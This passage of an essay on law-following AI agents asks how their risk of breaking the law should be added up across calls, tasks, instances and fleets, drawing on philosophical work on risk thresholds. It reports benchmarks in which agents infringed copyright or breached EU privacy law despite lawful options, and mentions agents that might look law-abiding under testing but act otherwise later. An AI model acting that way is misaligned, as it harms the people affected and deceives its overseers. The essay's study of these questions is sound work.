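# Over What Unit Should an AI Agent's Risk of Breaking the Law Be Added Up?

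## Law-following AI agents and acts that may be illegal

An AI agent is an AI system that does tasks on a computer with little supervision, such as sending messages, filing forms, moving money and making phone calls. People can break many laws from a desk, and a capable agent could break the same ones. One response is law-following AI. The term refers both to an AI agent designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means, and to the policy of requiring such a design in some settings. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) put forward the idea in its present form.

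An agent will often be unsure whether an act is legal. If it may act only when it has no doubt, it will do almost nothing, so its rule has to allow some risk, up to a limit. It is not obvious whether that limit should apply to a single telephone call, a whole assignment, or everything that every copy of the model does in a year. Nobody seems to have published work on exactly this question, so the relevant arguments come from related questions, such as how courts count offences and when two copies of a program are one agent.

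### What the agent refuses, and for whom

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. O'Keefe and colleagues compare two agents that are equally loyal to their principals. The first, which they call an AI henchman, obeys the law when doing so benefits its principal, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, and breaks it when the gain to the principal outweighs the risk. The second, a law-following agent, serves its principal only within the law, regardless of the chance of being caught. It refuses an order to extort money. If given an innocent order, such as to raise sales this quarter, it refuses to use fraud to carry it out.

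The authors care most that AI agents obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs). They care much less about jaywalking, and they do not ask agents to obey every law. They would also like the law to place duties on the agent itself, which is more contested.

O'Keefe and colleagues most want AI agents to follow the law when they work for government. In one of their scenarios, a president who is behind in the polls in 2032 orders a team of military cyber agents to assassinate an opponent. Human officers might refuse because they fear prison or disgrace, or because they have a conscience. An AI agent built only to do what its principal intends would not refuse, since by default it has none of these reasons. Punishment afterwards is a weak substitute for refusal when the wrongdoer is the state. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop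 on Law-Following AI* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than forty scholars at Cambridge, gives three reasons: immunity doctrines shield officials, a president can pardon them, and damages come out of public money. O'Keefe and colleagues say they are unsure when a legal requirement would be justified for private business.

Intent alignment means building an agent to do what its principal intends, so it offers no protection against a principal who intends something bad. The usual remedy is value alignment, which gives the agent moral constraints that no principal can override. O'Keefe and colleagues would rather use law for these constraints, because elected legislatures made much of it, its sources are fairly definite, and courts settle what it means, whereas no comparable body settles morality. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make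 the more modest claim that law is a "lower bound" that can be used alongside other approaches.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that law-following can be kept separate from value alignment. She argues that an agent that follows the letter of the law will find loopholes, while one that follows its spirit has to work out what the law is for, which requires moral judgment. The objection is strongest for vague standards, since an agent needs no moral insight to apply a precise rule, such as one that depends on whether it is past nine in the evening. She also warns that an agent may learn to appear law-abiding during testing and behave differently later, which is equally a problem for value alignment.

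### How often agents break the law in tests

In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) gave eleven language models, all released by December 2025, small commercial jobs that involved choosing the main picture for a web page, a design for a T-shirt or an image for an investor presentation. The models chose from 200 photographs, half of them public-domain pictures from the US National Park Service and half copyrighted stock images matched to look like them. The agents could tell the two kinds apart only from each file's metadata, which they had a tool to read. A lawful choice was always available.

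When the instructions did not mention copyright, the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, picked a copyrighted picture in about 38% of runs. Llama-4-Scout did so in about 50%, the rate expected from choosing at random. The 176 human participants, who had no legal training, did so about 36% of the time. When the instructions said to respect intellectual property, violations by people fell to between zero and 7%, depending on the job, while the proprietary models still infringed in roughly 10 to 18% of runs and the open-weights models in 18 to 25%.

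Hui and colleagues also read 100 of the violations. In about 45 of them, the agent had never opened the metadata. In about 25, it had opened the metadata but went ahead anyway, sometimes reasoning that a file in the project folder must already have a licence. Only about 10 involved an agent that noticed the risk and put the user's wishes first. The study covers one area of one country's law, and the researchers ruled out any plausible fair-use defence, so the percentages should not be generalised far. They do show that agents took an illegal route to a lawful goal when a legal one was open to them.

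Illegal orders need a different test, and Aithos, a foundation that studies AI decision-making, released one called LARA in May 2026. It puts an agent in a simulated business where the assigned job requires a breach of EU privacy or AI law. A follow-up, *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, added an instruction to obey EU law, the text of the statute and worked examples of the breach. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%. Aithos cautions that its rates do not carry over to ordinary use, since a second AI model steers each conversation towards the violation. A commenter on the follow-up objected that the deployer in these scenarios asks for the illegal act while also forbidding it. That is a fair criticism of the title, but people want law-following agents precisely for cases where a specific order conflicts with a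 general instruction to obey the law.

### Two questions left open

O'Keefe and colleagues end with a research agenda, and two of its items are relevant here. The first is how an agent should decide whether an act is likely to be illegal. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but then it might reach a wildly unorthodox conclusion and act on it. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, as US federal judges do when they have to guess how a state's highest court would rule. The agent must not, however, predict that it would win a case because it could bribe a juror or hide the evidence. Many rules that bind the executive branch also never come before a court, which leaves little to predict. This is less of a problem for a private business that its customers can sue. A prediction of a ruling is also naturally expressed as a probability, which a limit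 on risk requires.

The other item is how rigorously the agent should follow the law, including when, if ever, it may do something that it predicts may be unlawful. Their answer is "probably not 'never'", at least for some laws. Nobody expects perfect compliance from people, partly because it is hard to foresee how a law will apply to given facts, and legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. Lawfare adds that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. In a passage reprinted in the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues write that the agent must be able to tell whether an action "runs an undue risk of violating the law". They leave open how much risk is undue. Their research agenda gives no figure and does not discuss which acts to count together.

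### Doubt about facts and doubt about law

Take an AI agent that makes debt-collection calls for a collection agency. Suppose the law forbids such calls after 9 p.m. where the debtor lives, and forbids calls in an artificial voice without the debtor's consent.

It is 8.40 p.m. in the time zone of the debtor's area code, but people keep their numbers when they move, and the debtor may now live one zone further east, where it is 9.40. The law is clear, and the agent's doubt is about a fact, namely where the debtor is. It can usually reduce this kind of doubt by looking up a postal address, or remove most of it by waiting until the morning.

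Now suppose the agent knows where she lives, and knows that five years ago she ticked a box on a loan application agreeing to contact "by any means". The lender has since sold the debt. The agent may have every relevant fact and still not know whether her consent covers a call from an artificial voice on behalf of the new owner. Research might turn up a ruling, but there may be nothing to find until a court or regulator has settled the point. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the law is sometimes indeterminate.

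In the most common failure in *Copyright-Bench*, agents never opened the metadata, which left unresolved a factual question that one tool call would have answered. Some agents treated a file's presence in a folder as a licence. That failure is harder to classify, because they assumed a fact (that the user had bought the rights) and perhaps also a rule about what counts as permission.

Both doubts combine into a single risk that the call is illegal. If there is a 4% chance that the call is too late and an independent 3% chance that the consent is invalid, and either would make the call illegal, the risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.97, or about 6.9%. Over many calls, a wrong time zone affects only the calls to one debtor, while a wrong reading of the consent rule affects every call that relies on it.

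### How much risk to accept

The risk of illegality, *p*, is the probability, on the agent's evidence, that an act breaks a law the agent has to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues do not formally set out the possible attitudes to *p*, but three seem natural. The agent could refuse whenever *p* is above zero, only when *p* is one, or whenever *p* is above some threshold *t* between zero and one.

A rule of refusing at any risk above zero would stop the agent from working, though it sounds law-abiding. Any call to a debtor carries some risk, because the number may have passed to a stranger last week or the clock may be wrong. The rule also gives the agent no reason to check its facts. Looking up the debtor's address might cut the factual doubt from 4% to 0.1% and the total risk from 6.9% to 3.1%, but the rule would still forbid the call. Where the law also requires the agent to act, for example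 by sending the debtor a written notice by a certain date, not acting is risky too, so the rule forbids every option.

Refusing only at certainty has the opposite problem of allowing too much. An agent is hardly ever certain, so it would go ahead with a call that is 99% likely to be illegal. An agent could also avoid having to refuse by not checking whether an act is legal. The agents in *Copyright-Bench* that never opened the metadata could not have been certain that their picture was under copyright, so under this rule they did nothing wrong.

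The remaining option is a threshold. If *t* is 5%, the agent may not place the call when the risk is 6.9% but may when it is 3.1%, so looking up the address now makes a difference. The threshold can be lower for more serious laws. Unlike the henchman's calculation, it rules out any act whose risk is above *t*, however much the act would benefit the principal. Kolt and colleagues leave room for such a standard when they say that designers must choose a level of assurance and list probabilistic specifications and formal guarantees as the options. Choosing *t* is hard, and so is getting an agent to estimate *p* honestly. Another problem is that a thousand calls may each stay under the limit but together almost certainly include a violation.

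### Five ways to draw the boundary

A unit of aggregation is the set of acts whose risks one adds together before comparing the total with a limit. Five units are plausible. They involve two organisations. The developer trains the model, and the deployer, here the collection agency, uses it. The call counts are invented and cover a single month.

| Unit | What it takes in | In the example | Calls |
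|---|---|---|---|
| Action | One step with an effect outside the model | One call | 1 |
| Task | All the actions taken to carry out one assignment | Collecting one debtor's account | 5 |
| Instance | One running copy of a model, with its own context and memory | One copy working through 40 accounts | 200 |
| Deployment | All instances that one organisation runs for one purpose under one configuration | The agency's 50 copies | 10,000 |
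| Fleet | All running copies of a developer's models, across every deployment | 100 such agencies, and every other customer of the developer | 1,000,000, plus everything that is not a collection call |

The units do not always nest this way. One instance may start on an account and another may finish it, so the task spans two instances.

Anyone who measures illegal conduct also has to choose a unit. Hui and colleagues count by task, so a job with one copyrighted picture and a job with six would each count as one violation. Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made a similar choice in *EU-Agent-Bench*. They gave seven models 600 harmless requests, ten times each, in settings where an agent could carry out the request legally or illegally under EU law. The models acted legally in between 38% and 55% of the trials that counted. A trial scored zero if it contained one or more illegal tool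 calls. Under this scoring, the collection agent would fail once on an account whether it made one illegal call to the debtor or five.

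## Why a limit on risk needs a unit

Philosophers discussed the problem of adding up small risks well before anyone built an AI agent. Some moral theories contain absolute prohibitions, which no good consequence can override, and it is unclear how they apply to someone who does not know whether an act is prohibited. A risk threshold for a law-following agent has the same structure, because it forbids any act whose probability of breaking the law is above a certain level, whatever the benefits. The philosophers were writing about morality, so applying their arguments to a debt-collection agent goes beyond what they claimed.

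### The two skiers

The best-known case comes from Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Tarsney retells it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. A bystander with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. The bystander's moral theory requires killing people who are trying to murder others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who is a danger by accident. The bystander is too far away to tell whether either skier means to cause an avalanche.

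Suppose the threshold is 5%, and the bystander thinks each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Under the rule, the bystander should shoot the first skier and should also shoot the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the same rule forbids shooting both. Jackson and Smith thought this was an "especially implausible kind of moral dilemma" and rejected thresholds because of it.

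### Huemer's general form

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, showed that the problem extends beyond killing to any view that adopts a threshold and holds that one kind of reason outweighs any quantity of some lesser good. The principle at stake, which he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", is that if it is acceptable to do A whether or not one does B, and acceptable to do B whether or not one does A, then it is acceptable to do both.

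The principle applies only when each act is permissible whether or not the other is done. Huemer imagines a bomb-disposal officer who can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but will set it off by cutting both. Cutting red is permissible only if she leaves blue alone, so the case is not a counterexample to the principle. Unlike cutting the two wires, calling two different debtors involves separate acts, neither of which changes what the other does.

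Suppose two such calls, A and B, are each well worth making. Each has a risk of illegality *p* just below the threshold *t*, and their errors are independent.

1. The risk of A is below *t*, so the agent may make call A, whether or not it makes call B.
2. The risk of B is below *t*, so the agent may make call B, whether or not it makes call A.
3. By the principle, the agent may make both calls.
4. The chance that at least one call is illegal is 1 − (1 − *p*)², which is above *t*, so the agent may not make both calls.

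Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. Applying the threshold to single calls gives lines 1 and 2, and applying it to the pair gives line 4, so the inference to line 3 is the step that fails. The contradiction arises only if the limit applies to both single calls and pairs, so removing the contradiction means specifying which acts the limit covers.

With a threshold of 1%, two calls cause the contradiction if each carries a risk above about 0.501%. Any smaller risk above zero also causes it, but only after more calls.

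Huemer also describes the reverse case, in which the duty is to act. Suppose producing a great work of art matters more than any amount of help to the poor, and a donor should fund an artist if the chance of a masterpiece exceeds *t*. If two artists each have a chance slightly below *t*, the donor should fund neither when judging them separately, but should fund both when judging them as a pair. Legal duties could produce the same result. If an agent must file a report whenever the chance that the law requires one exceeds *t*, it may skip a thousand reports one by one, even though the law almost certainly required some of them.

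### The same calls at five levels

Suppose now that each call by the debt-collection agent has a chance *p* of 1 in 10,000 of being illegal, that the threshold is 1%, and that the errors are independent. The chance that *n* calls are all legal is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one illegal call is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The operation is larger than in the earlier table. Each account takes 50 calls, each copy of the agent works through ten accounts, the agency runs 20 copies, and the developer's customers include a thousand such agencies.

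| Unit | Calls | Chance of at least one illegal call | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 | 0.01% | Yes |
| Task | 50 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Instance | 500 | 4.9% | No |
| Deployment | 10,000 | 63% | No |
| Fleet | 10,000,000 | Almost 100% | No |

The agent behaves the same way in every row, but it stays within the limit at two levels and exceeds it at three. A single copy exceeds the limit on its 101st call, the first on its third account. A human collector making 50 calls a day would exceed it on the third morning, so the problem also arises for people, though rarely at the scale of ten million calls.

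Making each call safer helps only up to a point. To keep the deployment within 1%, the risk per call would have to fall to about one in a million, and to keep the fleet within 1%, to about one in a billion. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a debtor's time zone, let alone of how a court would read her consent. (Calls that share an error, such as one misreading of the consent rule, would give different totals.)

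### Giving up the principle about pairs

The simplest reply is to accept that each call is allowed, the campaign is not, and Huemer's principle is false. This sounds less strange for a designed rule than for a moral truth. A bank, for example, can let a clerk approve any loan below a certain sum and still cap the branch's total lending for the year.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, describes a society that can secure its future happiness by running a small risk, every week, of causing an innocent child to live in torture. Each week's risk is below the threshold, but over time the total rises above it. He asks how people could do something impermissible through a series of permissible acts. A calling agent would be in the same position. It checks every call and every call passes, but by the end it has carried out a forbidden campaign without reaching a call it should have refused.

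He also proves a more general result about rules that judge an act by its own risk against a fixed limit. Such a rule ought to meet four conditions:

- It gives a verdict on every act that matters morally.
- It forbids some acts that are not certain to be wrong.
- It allows some acts that carry a risk of being wrong.
- It treats morally equivalent conduct alike.

No rule of this kind can meet all four, because enough small permitted risks add up to the same risk as a single forbidden act. The threshold for a law-following agent is such a rule, so the result applies to it.

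Lee-Stronach mentions that one could avoid the problem by holding that there is a "privileged level of act-description" and refusing comparisons between levels. That amounts to choosing a unit, and he adds that the choice must not be ad hoc. Merely dropping the principle about pairs leaves two verdicts on the same calls, without settling which one the agent should obey. The bank avoids this because it has specified what each of its limits applies to.

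### Judging the whole course of action

A second reply is to keep the principle but deny that the acts are independent. On this view, the threshold applies to sequences of acts as well as single acts, so call B is acceptable only if the agent has not already used up the permitted risk on call A. Lines 1 and 2 of the argument are then false, because neither call is acceptable "whether or not" the agent makes the other.

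Huemer grants that this looks reasonable for two acts but thinks it is hopeless for two million. He imagines a policy that never runs a risk above a thousandth of the threshold *t* on any one occasion, which sounds more than careful enough. If *t* is 1%, an agent that runs the maximum risk of one in 100,000 on each call would still have to stop after about a thousand calls. Huemer's own example is criminal trials, where the view would forbid almost any justice system in a large society.

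Tarsney also asks whose acts belong to the sequence. If it includes other people's acts, then a call may be forbidden today because a rival agency took risks yesterday. If it includes only one's own, then two people with the same evidence about the same act but different histories must follow different rules. Tarsney also finds it implausible that one person may take a risk that another may not, merely because the second has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

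For the calling agent, this would mean that a copy that has made 100 calls must refuse the next one, while a new copy with the same file may make it. That seems less objectionable for software than for jurors, because nobody is treated unfairly when one copy stops and another takes over. But if a second copy can always take over, the limit achieves nothing, and the designers still have to decide whether the first copy's calls count toward the second's limit.

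In a variant Patrick Hawley proposed in 2008, the agent first eliminates every option whose chance of a violation is above the threshold, then chooses the best of the rest. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, objects that this sometimes eliminates every option. Suppose a doctor has thirty patients with the same symptoms, and each is 90% likely to respond well to drug A and 10% likely to respond well to drug B. The wrong drug does harm. The chance that drug A suits all thirty is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so giving it to everyone is about 96% likely to harm somebody. A 95% threshold eliminates that option. Giving everyone drug B is even more likely to harm somebody, and giving it to only some patients breaks the doctor's other duty, not to give a patient the riskier drug. Yet anyone who cared about the patients would give them all drug A.

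A limit on a whole batch could trap the collection agent in the same way when the law requires it to send every debtor a written notice.

Judging whole courses of action rules out the single act as the only unit, but it leaves most of the choice open because it does not settle where a course of action ends.

### Counting the risk to each victim

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 by applying the threshold to each person's risk separately. As Lee-Stronach reports their view, moral duties rest on the rights of individuals, and groups have no such rights. The bystander may therefore shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than the permitted risk of wrongful death. The 7.84% risk that at least one of them is wrongfully killed does not breach the limit, because the pair has no rights of its own.

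This reply does choose a unit, the victim, which is not among the five in the table. The agency's 10,000 calls go to 200 debtors, 50 calls each, so each debtor faces a risk of 0.5%. The deployment is within the limit, and so is the fleet if no debtor appears on two lists. But a debtor whom three agencies call 50 times each faces a risk of about 1.5%, which is over the limit even though no single agency has exceeded it with her. One victim's total can therefore include risk from different tasks, deployments and even developers.

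Huemer accepts that the reply makes some progress, but points out that two risky acts can threaten the same person. Lee-Stronach gives the example of a patient with three conditions, each needing a drug that might harm her. The risk from each drug is below the threshold but the combined risk is above it, so the original problem comes back even with a single victim. Limiting the total risk to each victim would solve this, but it would require deciding whose acts count toward the total.

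Huemer's other objection does more damage. Let the threshold be 10%. A soldier can end a war, and save many more lives than it costs, in any of three ways:

- He can shoot one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, where there is a 10% chance that all of them are innocent.
- He can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

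Only the first option exposes any particular person to a risk above 10%, so if the soldier has to choose between the first and the third, the rule requires him to destroy a city.

Suppose a debt collection agency's script picks 50 of its 10,000 debtors at random and calls them at midnight. The agency is certain to break the law 50 times, but each debtor had only a 0.5% chance of being called, so a limit of 1% risk per victim would allow the calls. A law-following agent should not run that script, so a limit per victim cannot be the only limit.

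It is also unclear who the victim is. Lee-Stronach distinguishes a duty owed to specified people from a duty owed to whoever turns out to be affected. On the second reading, harming "someone" is a single wrong whose probability rises with every patient, so the reply fails. Law adds a difficulty that the moral version does not face, because many offences, such as a false customs declaration or an unlicensed export, have no identifiable victim whose risk could be added up. Counting by victim suits privacy, consumer protection and the law of civil wrongs much better than it suits tax.

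### Letting the limit move

Perhaps the mistake is to use the same figure at every level, but Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, rejects two proposals for varying the figure. He argues against ignoring any possibility whose probability is below a threshold, and he divides up the possible outcomes of one act rather than a series of acts.

Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray and killing civilians. A rule lets them ignore any possibility below 0.3%. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it, so he faces one possibility of 0.4% and may not fire. If Doris's goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, holding 99 and 101 people, so she faces two possibilities of 0.2% each. She ignores both and fires. The two tests are equally dangerous, but the rule forbids only Boris's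 because it treats Doris's 0.4% risk as two separate risks.

Barrington argues against the natural repair, which is to lower the threshold when one divides the possibilities more finely. In Barrington's example, a third commander, Morris, may fire a test missile because its chance of going astray is just below 0.3%. Now suppose a raffle is added in which a successful test wins him one of a great many different prizes. Each way of succeeding becomes so improbable that the rule excludes it. Lowering the threshold far enough to count the successes again means the disaster is counted too, so offering Morris a prize makes a permitted test forbidden.

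The other proposal sets a separate threshold for each act. Barrington imagines someone who has promised not to play the trumpet while his housemate is at home, which happens on one random night a year. He may ignore risks below 1 in 350, so he may play. A billionaire friend then offers him a bet that pays a billion dollars if the housemate is in and costs a penny if not. To see that the bet is good, he has to take seriously the possibility he ignores when deciding to play. Separate thresholds for playing and betting would solve this, but the friend then says that playing a gold trumpet will count as accepting the bet. No single threshold gives the right answer for that combined act.

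If a movable limit were applied to conduct instead of outcomes, it would be stricter for a call than for a campaign. For example, if a deployment may run a 1% risk over 10,000 calls, each call may run a risk of about one in a million. If the calls are equally risky, judging them one at a time then gives the same verdict as judging the whole deployment. But the figure for each call depends on having set 1% for the deployment. Setting 1% for a fleet of a thousand such deployments would make it a thousand times stricter. Somebody therefore still has to choose which unit gets the fixed total before the limits for other units can be worked out.

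Barrington's own theory, Filtered Maximization, accounts for improbable outcomes. It gives each breach of duty a negative value, weights that value by its probability, rules out any act whose total is below a floor, and picks the best of the rest. In his example a killing counts as −10 million and the floor is −1,000, so an act may carry at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person. The method rightly treats Boris and Doris nearly alike. But the floor applies to each act, and a list of calls can be one act or many. If an illegal call counts as −100,000, a single call with a 1 in 10,000 risk scores −10 and passes, while a list of 101 such calls, counted as one act, scores −1,010 and fails.

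### Judging each choice alone

Tarsney begins with a reason for having a threshold, which many critics call arbitrary. In the example, someone with a ticket for a big game half remembers promising to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Let *p* be the probability that he promised. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is better than any outcome in which no duty is at stake, and breaking one is worse than any such outcome. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5.

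Painting gives him a probability *p* of an outcome worth at least 20, since he gets one only if he promised, and the game gives him a probability of 1 − *p*. At every other level of value, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach that level. So once *p* reaches one half, painting is at least as likely to reach every level and more likely to reach some. Painting then stochastically dominates the game, and Tarsney argues that it is irrational to choose a dominated option. This argument gives a threshold of 50% without anyone having to make up the number.

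A 50% limit is very lax for an agent that is supposed to obey the law. Tarsney says that a judge should worry about a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person, and he offers the 50% limit as a minimum requirement, to which other principles may add. The limit also doesn't restrict the combined risk of two acts, so it allows two independent acts that each have a 49% chance of breaking the law, even though the chance of at least one violation is 74%.

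For pairs he relies on a separate principle, Minimalism, which says that only the risk of a single choice can be compared with the threshold. A combination of choices has at most the status it inherits from its parts, so if the bystander may shoot each skier, he may shoot both. His reason is that absolutist theories do not trade one choice against another. They forbid a lie now even if it would keep the liar from telling five equally wrong lies later.

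Jackson and Smith also consider a bystander who is such a good shot that he can kill both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney answers that the bystander is still making two choices, because he could have spared either man. Tarsney suggests that choices correspond to the things an agent can control independently, but he admits that he has no worked-out account of this and that the lack of one may be fatal. If the only shot available would kill both skiers or neither, there is just one choice, and its risk is too high. The bystander may therefore kill both with one bullet only if he could also have killed them separately, which Tarsney concedes is extremely counterintuitive.

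Tarsney accepts that drawback because of a chain of cases in which every alternative looks worse to him. In the first case, one person is permitted to take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand strangers each do the same, which makes it about 99.996% likely that some innocent person dies. Next, one person takes all thousand risks, first over a lifetime, then all at once, then by pressing one button that carries out a thousand separate decisions, and then as a single decision. Two more steps lead to someone who knowingly kills ten named people to save ten thousand. An absolutist has to reject one of these steps, and Tarsney rejects the one where the thousand decisions become one.

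Minimalism's unit is close to the single action, but the number of choices a software agent makes depends on how somebody wrote the program. The calling agent makes 10,000 choices with a risk of 0.01% each if it can strike any name off its list, but only one choice, with a risk of 63%, if it must run the whole list or none of it. An agency could therefore turn a forbidden campaign into a permitted one by adding a delete button that the agent never uses.

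### Ranking duties above benefits

Lee-Stronach begins his defence by arguing that the paradox applies only to theories that judge an act by its own features, whatever the alternatives. He says that Kant and the other usual targets need not be read that way. A theory can instead rank moral considerations and compare the options. His example is an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, who puts pedestrians' lives above passengers' pleasure. She picks the option with the best expected result for safety and considers pleasure only to break a tie.

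This rule needs no threshold, but it is extremely cautious. Suppose a higher speed limit has a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 units of safety, and the present limit has a 45% chance of losing 2. The expected losses are 1 and 0.9, so someone following the rule must keep the present limit, however much pleasure they give up to reduce the expected loss by 0.1 units. A calling agent that ranked legality first in this way would never make a call unless not calling also carried a legal risk.

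Lee-Stronach therefore brings a threshold back. The official should ignore a possibility if it is far less likely than the most likely alternative, say by odds of more than 99 to 1, and she should choose the cutoff that would give the best results if she followed it as a rule. Barrington objects that describing the likely outcome in more detail changes the odds. Splitting a safe outcome into two equally likely versions halves the probability of the most likely alternative, so she may no longer be able to ignore the same risk. If the limit for a law-following agent were chosen in the way Lee-Stronach proposes, the agent would apply it one decision at a time, but the designers would set it by looking at the results of all those decisions together.

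In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach offers another model, in which the benefits weighed against a duty can never add up to more than a fixed ceiling. Suppose an illegal call counts as −1 million and the ceiling is 1,000. A call with a 1 in 10,000 risk of being illegal has an expected loss of 100, so it is worth making if its benefit is greater than 100. A campaign of 10,000 such calls has an expected loss of 1 million, which benefits capped at 1,000 cannot offset. A ceiling on benefits therefore raises the same question as a limit on risk, which is whether it covers one call or the whole campaign.

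Barrington finds a similar fault in theories that cap the value of saving lives. In one example, the head of a charity will save five million people by going to work, and can save one more by taking a car that costs a dollar more to drive. Saving the five million already brings the value close to the cap, so he should keep the dollar, according to these theories.

Lee-Stronach and Seth Lazar argued that theories which rank duties above benefits can handle risk, provided that there is a principled account of whether moral judgment should apply to single acts or to sequences of acts. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that his defence requires such an account, and he treats finding it as a separate task with its own chapter.

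## What is being added up

The collection agency's 10,000 calls, at an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 each, had a 63% chance of including at least one illegal call. The expected number of illegal calls was one, and the chance of more than three was 1.9%. Any of these figures could be called the cumulative risk, and the same calls may meet a limit on one figure but exceed a limit on another. Whoever sets a limit therefore has to choose which figure to limit, as well as which acts to count.

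### Four quantities

Let *n* be the number of acts in a unit and *N* the number that turn out to be illegal. Act *i* has a risk *pᵢ* of being illegal, or *p* if all the risks are equal, and *sᵢ* measures how serious the violation would be.

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Chance of at least one violation | P(*N* ≥ 1) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ |
| Expected number of violations | E[*N*] = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ* |
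| Chance of more than *k* violations | P(*N* > *k*) = 1 − the sum, for *j* from 0 to *k*, of C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ |
| Expected severity | *s*₁*p*₁ + *s*₂*p*₂ + … + *sₙpₙ* |

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* acts out of *n*. The formulas for the two chances assume equal risks and independent errors. The two expected values need neither assumption, because expected values add even when the risks differ and the errors are dependent.

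When the total is small, the chance of at least one violation is almost the same as the expected number of violations. At the same risk per call, a hundred calls have a 0.995% chance of at least one violation and an expected number of 0.01. As the total grows, the chance levels off just below 100% while the expected number keeps rising. An agency with ten expected illegal calls and a fleet with a thousand are both almost certain to have at least one.

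The chance of at least one violation is never higher than the expected number of violations. So capping the expected number at 0.01 keeps that chance at or below 1%, even if nobody knows how the errors are related.

A limit on the chance of more than *k* violations suits someone who will tolerate a few mistakes but not many. *k* has to fit the size of the unit, because three illegal calls would be a lot for one debtor's account but very few for a fleet.

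Severity matters because a call at five past nine is a much smaller wrong than a threat to have the debtor arrested. Suppose a late call counts as 1 and a threat as 100, and each of the agency's 10,000 calls has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being late and a 1 in a million chance of including a threat. Late calls and threats each add 1 to the expected severity, although threats are a hundred times rarer. The two chances can also account for severity, as the chance of at least one serious violation, which here is about 1% for threats, or the chance that the total severity of all violations exceeds some ceiling.

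In an early online discussion of law-following AI, a commenter suggested restricting an AI's objective to permit only actions with a probability below 0.0001 of breaking any law, or only actions for which the expected number of broken laws is below 0.001. Individual laws or groups of laws could also have their own limits, the commenter added, depending on the penalties. Both limits apply to a single action, so they differ only because one action can break several laws. An action with a 0.00009 chance of breaking twenty laws at once would meet the first limit but fail the second, because the expected number of broken laws is 0.0018. The difference is much larger when the limits apply to many actions whose errors are related.

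### When one mistake makes every call illegal

Suppose every call depends on the same reading of the consent rule. With probability *q* the reading is wrong and all the calls are illegal. Otherwise each call is illegal independently with probability *r*, perhaps because the agent has the wrong time zone. Then:

- the risk of a single call is *p* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*
- the chance of at least one violation in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ
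- the expected number of violations is *np*

Suppose a fleet makes 10 million calls and *p* is 1 in 10,000. The two extreme cases are *q* = 0, where all errors are independent, and *r* = 0, where the only possible error is the shared one.

| | Independent errors | One fully shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one violation | Almost 100% | 0.01% |
| Expected number of violations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
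| Chance of more than 2,000 violations | Almost 0% | 0.01% |
| What happens | Almost certainly between 900 and 1,100 illegal calls | Usually none, but all 10 million if the reading is wrong |

The fleet with a shared error has the same chance of at least one violation as a single call, so by that measure the two are equally safe. A limit on that chance would also give a developer a reason to make errors more alike. Suppose each call's legality at first depends on a separate judgment about consent, and the developer then makes every copy follow one legal opinion that is no more reliable than those judgments were. The expected number of violations is still 1,000, but the chance of at least one falls from almost 100% to 0.01%, so the fleet now meets a 1% limit that it used to fail.

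Issuing a single opinion can make sense because a lawyer can check it far more easily than 10 million judgments, and correcting it fixes every later call. If the calls are spread evenly over a month and somebody always corrects a wrong opinion after the first day, a wrong opinion will produce about 333,000 illegal calls instead of 10 million. That would cut the expected number of violations from 1,000 to about 33. When errors are independent, finding one illegal call does little to prevent the others.

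The expected number also has a weakness. It is 1,000 in both columns, so it does not distinguish a near-certainty of about 1,000 illegal calls from a small chance of 10 million. Someone especially worried about the second outcome could limit the chance of more than, say, 2,000 violations, but the limit would have to be below 0.01%, since a limit of 1% would permit the shared error whatever the value of *k*.

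Most agents will make both kinds of error. For the agency's 10,000 calls, the chance of at least one violation is 63% if none of each call's risk comes from the shared reading, about 39% if half does, 9.5% if nine-tenths does, and 0.01% if all of it does. The expected number of violations is one in every case. For the fleet of 10 million calls, a violation is almost certain even if only a tenth of the risk is independent.

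When *q* and *r* are both small, the correlation between the errors on two calls is close to *q*/*p*, the fraction of the risk that is shared. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always occur together. Studies of how often models make the same mistakes therefore give a rough idea of which column a real fleet would resemble.

### Copies of one model

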